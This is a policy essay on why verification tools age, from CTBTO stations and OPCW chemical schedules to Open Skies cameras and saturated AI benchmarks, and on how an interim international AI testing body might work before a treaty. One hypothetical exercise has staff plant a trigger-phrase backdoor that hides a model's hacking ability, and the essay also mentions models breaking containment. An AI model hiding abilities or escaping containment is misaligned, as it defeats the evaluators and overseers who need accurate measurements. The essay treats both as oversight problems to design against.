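Even if China and the United States agreed on how to test AI models, the tests might be out of date before a treaty based on them took effect. The older verification bodies also had to replace their tools, some much faster than others, depending mostly on whether the thing they measured kept changing.

### Ageing stations, unchanging signals

An underground nuclear explosion sends the same kinds of waves through rock today as it did in 1996, and xenon-133 decays at the same rate, so the test ban's monitoring network never has to change the signals it is designed to detect. Old recordings also stay useful because analysts can search for weak signals by comparing new data with recordings of earlier events, as Kitov did for the alleged Chinese test. The data centre's archive now covers about 30 years.

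The network has become more precise as it has grown. Pérez Campos (2025), in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, lists the area to which analysts could narrow the location of each North Korean test. It was 880 square kilometres in 2006, with 53 percent of the planned facilities installed, and 109 in 2017, with 90 percent installed. Part of this gain came about because the later explosions were larger. Between the tests of February 2013 and January 2016, the network gained 15 facilities, but the area grew slightly, from 181 to 193 square kilometres, probably because the second explosion was a little weaker.

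The equipment ages, even though the signals it detects stay the same. In a CTBTO survey, station operators reported that most of their systems had been running for more than 16 years. According to CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026), the oldest station with underwater microphones is 26 years old and the median age is 20 years, about the design life of such stations.

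These stations are also the most expensive to replace. In February 2010 a tsunami destroyed the one on Robinson Crusoe Island, off the coast of Chile. The commission spent four years and more than $20 million rebuilding it, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. Repairing a station can avoid some of this expense. The station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, lost one of its two groups of microphones to an undersea fault. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that technicians restored the group without a full rebuild, with support from the United States, Britain and four other countries.

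The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totaled about $3.15 billion, according to CTBTO. About $558 million of this was for installing and upgrading stations, an average of $19 million a year. In 2025 the commission spent $23.5 million from the fund for this purpose. It worked on 62 replacement projects that year and finished 13. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing.

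The staff do not think this is enough. *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025) assesses what the network will need over the 20 years from 2026 and finds a "critical funding gap". About 36 percent of the stations apparently needed their equipment replaced. Spare parts are running low, some specialised suppliers may disappear, and stations of similar age could fail at the same time.

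In *Opening Statement of the Executive Secretary*, Floyd (2024) told members that keeping funding at its current level "won't work". A year later they still froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, adding only part of an earlier surplus. The staff have an interest in a larger budget, but governments that would help to pay for it share their concern. EEAS's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) warned of growing "technical debt", the backlog of replacement work that members have put off.

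If enough stations failed, the data centre would locate fewer events to within 1,000 square kilometres. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list this among the main risks. Inspectors may not search an area larger than 1,000 square kilometres, so worn-out stations could also make on-site inspections less useful.

The commission has already replaced much of its original technology. Its communications network is in its third generation, and the latest rebuild of its analysis software began in 2018. In 2025 it installed five new systems for detecting radioactive gases. It could make these changes without amending the treaty because technicians only had to show that the new equipment met the technical requirements.

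### New poisons and an old list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on the convention's lists. In 2018 attackers used Novichok, a type of nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Chemistry World points out that this broke the convention even though Novichok agents were not then on its lists.

Routine verification depends much more on the lists. States may keep small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the OPCW monitors them down to the milligram. Once a substance is on that schedule, the OPCW can also monitor the ingredients for making it. A state could hold an unlisted agent without declaring it under these rules, even though the state had no right to use it as a weapon.

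The Soviet Union developed Novichok during the Cold War, years before the convention entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The convention's schedules nevertheless stayed the same for 22 years. After the attack on Skripal, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents. Russia objected at first but dropped its objection once the other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals.

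The States Parties approved the changes to the schedules on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, 2019). They had never amended the schedules before. A second OPCW note (2020) explained what governments would have to declare and how this would affect inspections from 7 June 2020, when the changes took effect. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives a later date for Canada, 5 February 2021.

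The new list was incomplete within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and five independent laboratories analysed the case. In a presentation, the chemist Stefano Costanzi (2020) explained that the poison was a Novichok agent that the amended schedules did not cover, although it resembled two of the chemicals that states had just added. He suspected A-262 or a close relative.

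The laboratories could identify a substance that was not on any list because their instruments measure the masses of its fragments, which do not depend on its legal status. Their methods therefore stayed useful for longer than the schedules. The laboratories still need reference data, and someone has to add new agents to the database.

Inspection instruments age too, even if they are never used in a real inspection. The test ban commission has projects to renew infrared and other cameras that it bought for inspections it has never been allowed to carry out. Governments also want a say in which types of instrument chemical inspectors use. If a manufacturer stops making an approved model, the OPCW may need its members' agreement to a successor as well as the money to buy it.

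### From film to digital cameras

The signatories of the Open Skies treaty spent much of the 1990s working out how to test film cameras. By 2007, five years after the treaty entered into force, digital cameras dominated aerial photography, according to the group responsible for sensors in a report published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Kodak later announced that it would stop making two of the three types of film it produced for Open Skies.

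The Open Skies members were slow to switch from film to digital sensors. According to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*, they first discussed digital sensors in 2007 and accepted in 2010 that they would have to switch. At the 2010 conference, the American official Rose Gottemoeller said that old film cameras were "no longer adequate", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Eyes Improved Open Skies Gear* reported. The first digital certification, of a Russian An-30, came in 2014.

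Each new combination of aircraft and camera needed a new certification. In 2016 Russia submitted data for a digital camera on a larger aircraft, the Tu-154. SC Magazine's *Russia seeks to use 'high-powered digital cameras' on planes flying over U.S* puts the certification period at 120 days. The US State Department said Russia could not use the camera on treaty flights until it was certified and all members agreed that it met the rules, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*.

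Preparations for a certification could take far longer than 120 days. A Russian official told the aviation news site Ruaviation that his country had carried out about 300 flight and ground tests of its digital equipment over three years before a certification that included the An-30B. Fifty foreign experts attended a preliminary certification, and 64 experts from 22 member states attended the final one.

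The treaty's limit of 30 centimetres stayed the same when the members replaced film cameras with digital ones. Inspectors still checked the height at which a sensor could operate, and the new American digital cameras stayed within the treaty's limits, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*. The OSCE reported that the members expected to save money, because digital cameras need no film or chemical processing and the new rules let governments buy ordinary commercial models.

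But by 2017, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, customers could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, finer than the 30 centimetres allowed for Open Skies cameras. Countries without spy satellites no longer needed the flights to get images that detailed. The flights still had advantages, since members chose the route together and received the same pictures.

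### Rising scores on AI tests

AI tests, by contrast, become outdated because models improve while the difficulty of the questions stays fixed. Once every leading model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test is saturated, and its scores no longer show which model is more capable or by how much.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research organization Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI declared the level saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

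The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the first was for the original 50 problems and the second was for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026. The corrections may explain some of the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, but they cannot explain most of it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a "time horizon" of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. This scale has no maximum, but METR needs tasks long enough to measure the best models.

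In January 2026, METR announced in *Time Horizon 1.1* that it had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including an increase from 14 to 31 in those that take eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The enlarged collection had reached its limit for the strongest models after about four months, although METR could still use it for weaker ones.

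A verification body can still use a saturated test if it only needs to know whether a model has reached a certain level. If almost every model that passes a hacking test could cause serious damage, the body can keep using the test after the leading models have passed it, as the Open Skies members kept their 30-centimetre limit. But this works only if the questions stay secret, as with Scale AI's chemistry test.

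### How many tests an interim period would use up

This calculation illustrates how short-lived tests could affect a body that waits years for its treaty, but it is not a forecast. If every test lasts 14 months, like FrontierMath Tier 4, the number of test generations used up in an interim period is its length in months divided by 14. The last column assumes that tests last 36 months instead.

| Interim period | Length in months | Generations at 14 months each | Generations at 36 months each |
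|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional civil aviation organization | 22 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Chemical weapons, from the Paris resolution to entry into force | 51.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Open Skies, from signature to entry into force | 117 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| Nuclear test ban commission, so far | 360 | 25.7 | 10.0 |

An AI testing body that lasted as long as the test ban commission has would need about 26 generations of tests. Even if each test stayed useful for three years, it would need ten generations. A body that lasted only as long as the aviation organization did would need one or two.

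The 14-month figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a single test of mathematics, and nobody knows whether a test of dangerous biological knowledge would last as long. Tests could last longer if progress slows, but METR's experience suggests that some could reach their limits sooner.

How long a test stays useful also depends on how quickly members approve it. The chemical weapons commission needed almost two years to agree on the details of its laboratory tests. An AI test that lasted 14 months would be saturated before such a negotiation ended. Under Open Skies, seven years passed between the first discussion of digital sensors and the first certification, enough time for six such AI tests to be saturated one after another. Even a 120-day procedure would take up more than a quarter of the 14 months.

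Members could avoid this by agreeing on how to write and check tests, and letting the staff choose the questions. Proficiency tests for laboratories already work roughly this way. The test ban commission evaluates its laboratories every year with new exercises, without its members having to negotiate new rules each time.

The comparison with laboratories is limited because the laboratories' task does not become harder every year. When AI testers replace saturated questions with harder ones, they also have to show that the old and new scores mean the same thing. METR found that the changes in its January results came mainly from the new set of tasks and from random variation between runs. Open Skies members could photograph the same kind of painted bars with film and digital cameras, but AI testers have no equally simple standard.

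### What could last longer than the questions

Capability limits would probably become outdated almost as quickly as the tests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human task times could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30 percent, and does not rule out a reduction of up to 60 percent. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore have a true horizon of little more than six. If a treaty set its limit at ten hours, governments could argue about whether that model had crossed it, and a better set of tasks might change the answer even if the model stayed the same.

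A secure room where outside testers can examine an unreleased model remains useful when they change their questions. The test ban commission's technology centre near Vienna stores equipment, hosts training and lets staff test new instruments, so it does not depend on one device. By contrast, the American film laboratory in Ohio had special equipment that was valuable only as long as Open Skies crews used film. Similarly, the walls and locks of an AI testing room might last for decades, but testers would have to replace its computers whenever new models needed more powerful ones.

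Trained staff can also move from one tool to the next. An analyst who understands how an explosion differs from an earthquake can learn new software, and someone who has designed several AI tests knows common ways they go wrong. But people leave, and skills fade without practice, which is one reason for the exercise in Namibia. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list the loss of expert knowledge among the risks to the monitoring network, and Floyd told members that maintaining the network is as much about people as about equipment. The commission trains local operators whenever its staff visit a station.

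Confidentiality rules have a good chance of lasting because they govern who may see information, whatever it is about. The chemical weapons commission adopted its confidentiality policy in 1995. The 2019 amendments changed which chemicals states had to declare but gave no reason to change who could read the declarations. An AI developer would have similar worries about confidentiality if testers saw its unpublished models, even as the models changed. The technology used to enforce such rules becomes outdated faster. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar warn that quantum computers could undermine the methods that protect the monitoring network's data from tampering.

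Inspections of computer chips and data centres have the least evidence behind them, since no treaty provides for them. They might stay useful because they would rely partly on physical facts, as seismic monitoring does. A large data centre needs a building, electricity and cooling, and its owner cannot easily hide all three. But a rule that named particular types of chip would need amending whenever manufacturers brought out new ones, much as the chemical schedules needed amending for Novichok. A limit on total computing power would avoid naming chips, but it could also become outdated if developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

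## What an interim AI testing body could do before a treaty

Governments and scientists called several times in 2026 for an international body to oversee frontier models. A treaty to create one would probably take years to negotiate, and the proposals differ on what should happen in the meantime.

### Proposals for the time before binding rules

In September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with 22 signatories. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), urges UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

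For the nearer term, the signatories also called on companies to have independent evaluators test models before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. But as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires nobody to test anything.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower task. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set standards for containment, which means preventing a model under test from reaching outside computers. The scientists want anyone who develops or tests models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately,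 while governments work on formal oversight. They consider voluntary promises insufficient, but containment would remain voluntary until governments pass laws requiring it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described most clearly how voluntary testing could become mandatory. Under the plan he published in summer 2026, TechCentral reported, AI companies would fund an American standards body with a majority of independent experts on its board. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, any model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. American law would make the tests binding, so no treaty would be needed. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power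 to block unsafe models.

At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, made joint commitments on AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository of testing tools. On incidents, they agreed to align their definitions and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

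Judging by the lists published at the time, eight of the Network's ten members supported the September appeal, the Paris declaration or both. South Korea and the United States supported neither. An interim body could therefore find willing members among governments that already test models together, but it might lack the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

### Whose consent each function needs

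An interim body could start most of its work without a treaty, but it would need different people's consent for each function.

| Function | Could it start without a treaty? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Yes, the Network has begun | The institutes that use them |
| Graded comparison of testers | Yes, with openly available models | The participating institutes |
| Incident reports | Yes, but with gaps | Developers, unless national law requires reports |
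| Practice inspection of a data centre | Yes, as an exercise | The operator, its customers and the host government |
| Confidentiality rules | Yes, for the body's staff | Member governments, and developers by contract |
| Findings about a named developer | Measurements, but no binding verdicts | The developer, if the model is not public |

Institutes can agree on common methods and share best practices with very little formality and no binding obligations. Norway does not belong to the Network, but on 12 November its digital minister and the British AI minister committed to exploring closer cooperation between their testing institutes, including sharing best practices. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* contains no binding obligations.

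If the public repository planned in Paris included the test questions, developers could train their models on them, which could make some tests useless. An interim body could publish its procedures, grading rules and a few sample questions, and keep the rest secret.

A graded comparison would show which institutes can test competently, as proficiency tests do for chemical laboratories. The organizers would alter a set of models, give the same set to every institute without revealing the changes, and compare each institute's results with the known answer. They would not need developers' consent if they used models that anyone can download. Because governments might object to a public ranking that embarrassed their own institute, the body could publish the results under code numbers and tell each institute only its own number, at least in the first year.

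### Incident reports

A registry is useful only if everyone reports the same kinds of incident. If a model under test connects to an outside computer but causes no damage, one developer might report a containment failure while another treats it as an ordinary software fault. The body would first have to define which incidents to report and how soon. Only the registry's participants would need to accept these rules.

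The developer usually knows most about an incident but may prefer not to disclose it, because a company that reports honestly could appear more dangerous than one that reports nothing. The body should therefore also accept reports from the owners of attacked systems and compare the two accounts. Employees could be a third source, since the governments that signed the Paris declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

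A low number of reports to an international registry would not show that models were well contained. A national law could make reporting compulsory without waiting for a treaty, but only for companies within that country's reach. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for high-risk incidents in September. They could use it to warn each other without telling the registry.

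### A practice inspection of a data centre

If a future treaty limited how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, inspectors would need to check what large data centres were doing. They could practise this now with a willing operator. The operator would declare how many AI chips it had and what they had been used for during the past month. Inspectors would count some of the chips, read the electricity meters and compare the declaration with computer logs.

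The operator could not give permission alone, because its customers rent the machines and the logs might reveal their business secrets. The host government might also have rules about foreigners entering the building. An exercise would help establish how much inspectors can learn without seeing a customer's data or the model itself. Electricity use, for example, can show that chips are busy, but probably not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. As in the test ban exercises, the inspectors would learn little about how an unwilling host might delay them.

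### Secrets and named developers

The chemical weapons commission applied its confidentiality policy to its own staff before the convention was in force, and an AI body could do the same through employment contracts. Developers would want to know who could see an unreleased model, whether testers could copy anything, and who would be liable for a leak. The body could answer these questions in a contract with each developer. Staff contracts cannot protect the body's records from local courts, so it would also need an agreement with its host country.

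These rules would not remove the risk that verification leaks sensitive information. One proposed international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, accepts that risk on the grounds that a race to build superintelligence would be worse. A government that doubts the danger of such a race has less reason to accept the risk.

The body could publish some findings about a named developer without a treaty. For example, it could report how often a model completed certain hacking tasks and explain how testers measured this. It would not need the developer's permission to publish results for a public model, although the model's terms of use might restrict testing. For an unreleased model, the contract with the developer would determine what the body could publish. The contract should let the developer comment on a draft and remove genuine secrets,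 but not suppress a result because it is embarrassing.

Testers could check some promises that developers have already made. Developers that signed the Paris declaration promised to set up ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. With a developer's permission, testers could watch a demonstration of a shutdown and report whether it worked. They could not find that a developer had broken an international rule, because there is no such rule yet.

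### A hypothetical two-year agreement

In this example, ten states sign an interim agreement. All the terms and figures are hypothetical.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Duration | Two years, with one extension of two years if seven members agree |
| Annual budget | €20 million: two large members pay 25 percent each, three medium-sized ones 10 percent each, five small ones 4 percent each |
| Access | Contracts with developers give testers 20 working days before release and a version without safeguards |
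| Government orders | A member that tells a developer to withhold a model must notify the body within five days, and may do so for at most 30 days |
| Comparison | One blind test of all ten institutes each year |
| Inspection | One practice inspection of a data centre in the second year |
| Transfer | A permanent body receives the staff contracts, questions, records and money. If none exists, the staff return or destroy developers' secrets |

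Each large member pays €5 million a year, each medium-sized member €2 million and each small member €800,000. If a large member does not pay, the body loses a quarter of its income. The test ban commission gives members a year's grace before suspending their vote, but this body lasts only two years, so the ten states suspend the vote of a member that has not paid after 90 days.

For the first comparison, the staff make several versions of an openly available model. They train one version to be better at hacking and another to hide this ability unless the user includes a certain phrase. Every institute receives the versions under code names and runs 100 hacking tasks five times on each. The staff run the same tests, and one version succeeds in 60 percent of the staff's 500 attempts.

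An institute that tests equally well could still get a slightly different figure by chance. If every attempt has a 60 percent chance of success and does not affect the others, the standard error of the difference between two such results is:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

Chance alone would produce a difference of more than two standard errors, about six points, in roughly one comparison in 20. A result of 57 percent is therefore within the expected range, but an institute that reports 48 percent should look for a mistake. With ten institutes, the staff should expect about one false alarm every two years for each version, so they ask an institute to repeat the test before giving it a bad grade.

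The version with the hidden ability is a harder problem because an institute could run all 100 tasks correctly and still miss the ability if it never tried the phrase. The staff therefore grade separately whether the testers noticed something was wrong, for example by examining the model's internal workings. They write new questions for the second year because the first set may already be too easy for the latest models.

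In a practice inspection, the operator of a data centre declares what is in each of its 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and the organizers arrange for 50 of the declarations to be false. If the inspectors check 60 racks at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. The chance falls to zero if the operator may close off the room that holds all 50 falsely declared racks. Members would learn that the rules on closed areas can matter more than the number of inspectors.

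### When a host government withholds a model

Suppose the body has contracts with five leading developers, three of them based in one large member state. Ten months into the agreement, that state's government tells the three companies not to give their next models to foreign testers until its own experts have examined them. The companies comply. This does not break their contracts, because few companies would sign one that required them to defy their own government.

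The government notifies the body within five days, as agreed, and says access will resume on day 30. The staff announce that they have not tested the new models. Without the announcement, people might mistake the body's silence for a clean result.

Even if the government keeps its word, the delay leaves less time for testing. One of the companies plans to release its model on day 40, which gives the testers about seven working days instead of 20. They can drop some of the tests or ask the company to wait. Waiting would lose the company money, and nothing in the agreement requires it to wait.

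If the government does not restore access on day 30, it breaks its agreement with the other nine members. They can complain publicly and, if they have given themselves the power, suspend its voting rights. That penalty may matter little to a government that has the models it wants. Similarly, the United States kept its access to monitoring data when it lost its vote in Vienna. The government could also stop paying its €5 million.

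The testers can still examine a model after the company releases it to the public, though by then its safeguards are in place and the launch is over. If the company releases it only to selected customers, the testers may not be able to examine it at all.

A stronger option is for the nine governments to pass laws requiring an independent test before anyone sells a frontier model in their countries, as Hassabis proposes for the United States. A developer that withheld a model from testing would then lose customers there. But nine parliaments are unlikely to pass such laws during a two-year agreement, and companies in those countries would lose access to untested models while foreign competitors used them. A government with a large market could threaten to block sales more credibly than one with a small market.

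The comparison tests and the practice inspection go ahead, since they do not need the withheld models. After two years, the members have better testers and know more about inspections. But they have no pre-release results for the newest models from three of the five developers, and those models may include the most dangerous ones.

In the real access dispute of 2026, the United States had not signed any agreement like this one, so it did not have to give anyone notice or an end date. Britain regained its access by lobbying. Ten governments might succeed where a small country could not, but they too would have to lobby.

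### What would make findings credible

A tester who depends on a developer for money or future access has a reason to be lenient. Hassabis would let companies fund the testing but give independent experts a majority on the board. That could work if each company paid according to a fixed formula and could not choose its testers or reduce its payment after a bad result. Government funding would make testers less dependent on companies but more dependent on member governments, which might want their own companies to do well. An institute from another country should therefore repeat the most important tests.

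The body would also have to publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to find errors, which conflicts with keeping the questions secret. A second institute could use the same questions and report whether it got a similar result, so readers would not have to rely on one team's word. Readers could also see how both institutes had done in the blind comparison.

With every finding, the body should state how many days the testers had, which version they tested, and with which safeguards and tools. These details matter most when testers find nothing, because one documented success proves that a model can do a task, while repeated failures may only show that the testers did not know how to get the model to do it. "The model cannot help with a cyberattack" would be a much stronger claim than "we found no such ability in five days with the public version".

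The test ban commission's first statement on the alleged Chinese test of 2020 would have been clearer if it had stated the limits of what the network could detect. An AI testing body should publish the limits of what it can detect from the beginning.

Like the commission, the body could also have staff report measurements and leave governments to interpret them. Without an agreed limit on a model's abilities, staff who called a model "too dangerous" would be making a political judgement. Staff could still quickly warn governments about any serious ability they found.

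### Objections to starting early

As critics can point out, the withheld models in the example show that companies and their governments would largely control the evidence about unreleased models. National laws could change this, and some officials think theirs are already strong enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reported. But no European law can apply to a model that a developer never offers in Europe.

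The leading states may also stay out. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this at the Security Council the next day and said a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump also ruled out closer cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The same reasoning applies to shared testing, because a foreign tester would learn how far ahead American companies are.

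Supporters can reply that a body with no power to block a model is not a global regulator, and that Kratsios accepted international dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, although his government did not sign the declaration. The United States has joined some parts of international work while boycotting others, as it did in Vienna. However, none of this suggests that the administration would let an international body test the most advanced US models, so for now the body would have to be useful without them.

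China signed neither the September appeal nor the Paris declaration, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" under the UN. A body founded by ten friendly states might look to China like one of the "exclusive small circles" that Fu criticised. The founders could invite Chinese scientists to observe the comparison tests from the first year and include Chinese open models in them. Singapore's foreign minister has suggested considering a UN framework convention, which would bring in more countries but probably take longer.

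Other critics ask what the body would verify when states have not agreed on any rule. It could not verify compliance, and calling its work "verification" would mislead people. But governments cannot sensibly negotiate a limit on a model's hacking ability if their testers measure that ability differently. The Open Skies signatories agreed on a limit first and then on how to measure it. AI testers would have to agree on measurements before governments agree on a limit, and governments might later choose a limit the tests do not fit.

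Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, is sceptical of voluntary systems in general. In TechCentral, he pointed out that international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because breaking their standards carried penalties. When compliance is voluntary, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also feared that a process limited to companies would let governments appear to act without doing so.

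An interim body could become a substitute for a treaty in this way, much as GATT's provisional application replaced its full entry into force. The two-year limit in the example would force governments to decide whether to continue, but they could keep renewing the agreement without improving it. Doing so would be harder to defend if the staff had to publish a yearly list of the models they could not test, the inspections they could not carry out, and the governments or companies that had refused them access.

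Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The signatories partly agree. They described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger isolation could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

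If LeCun is right, governments have less reason to limit what models can do, but they still have a reason to collect incident reports and check containment. Airlines and their regulators investigate engineering failures so that others can avoid them. An interim body could begin with incident reports and containment checks without first settling whether AI threatens humanity, and its records would help show how many incidents better engineering would have prevented.
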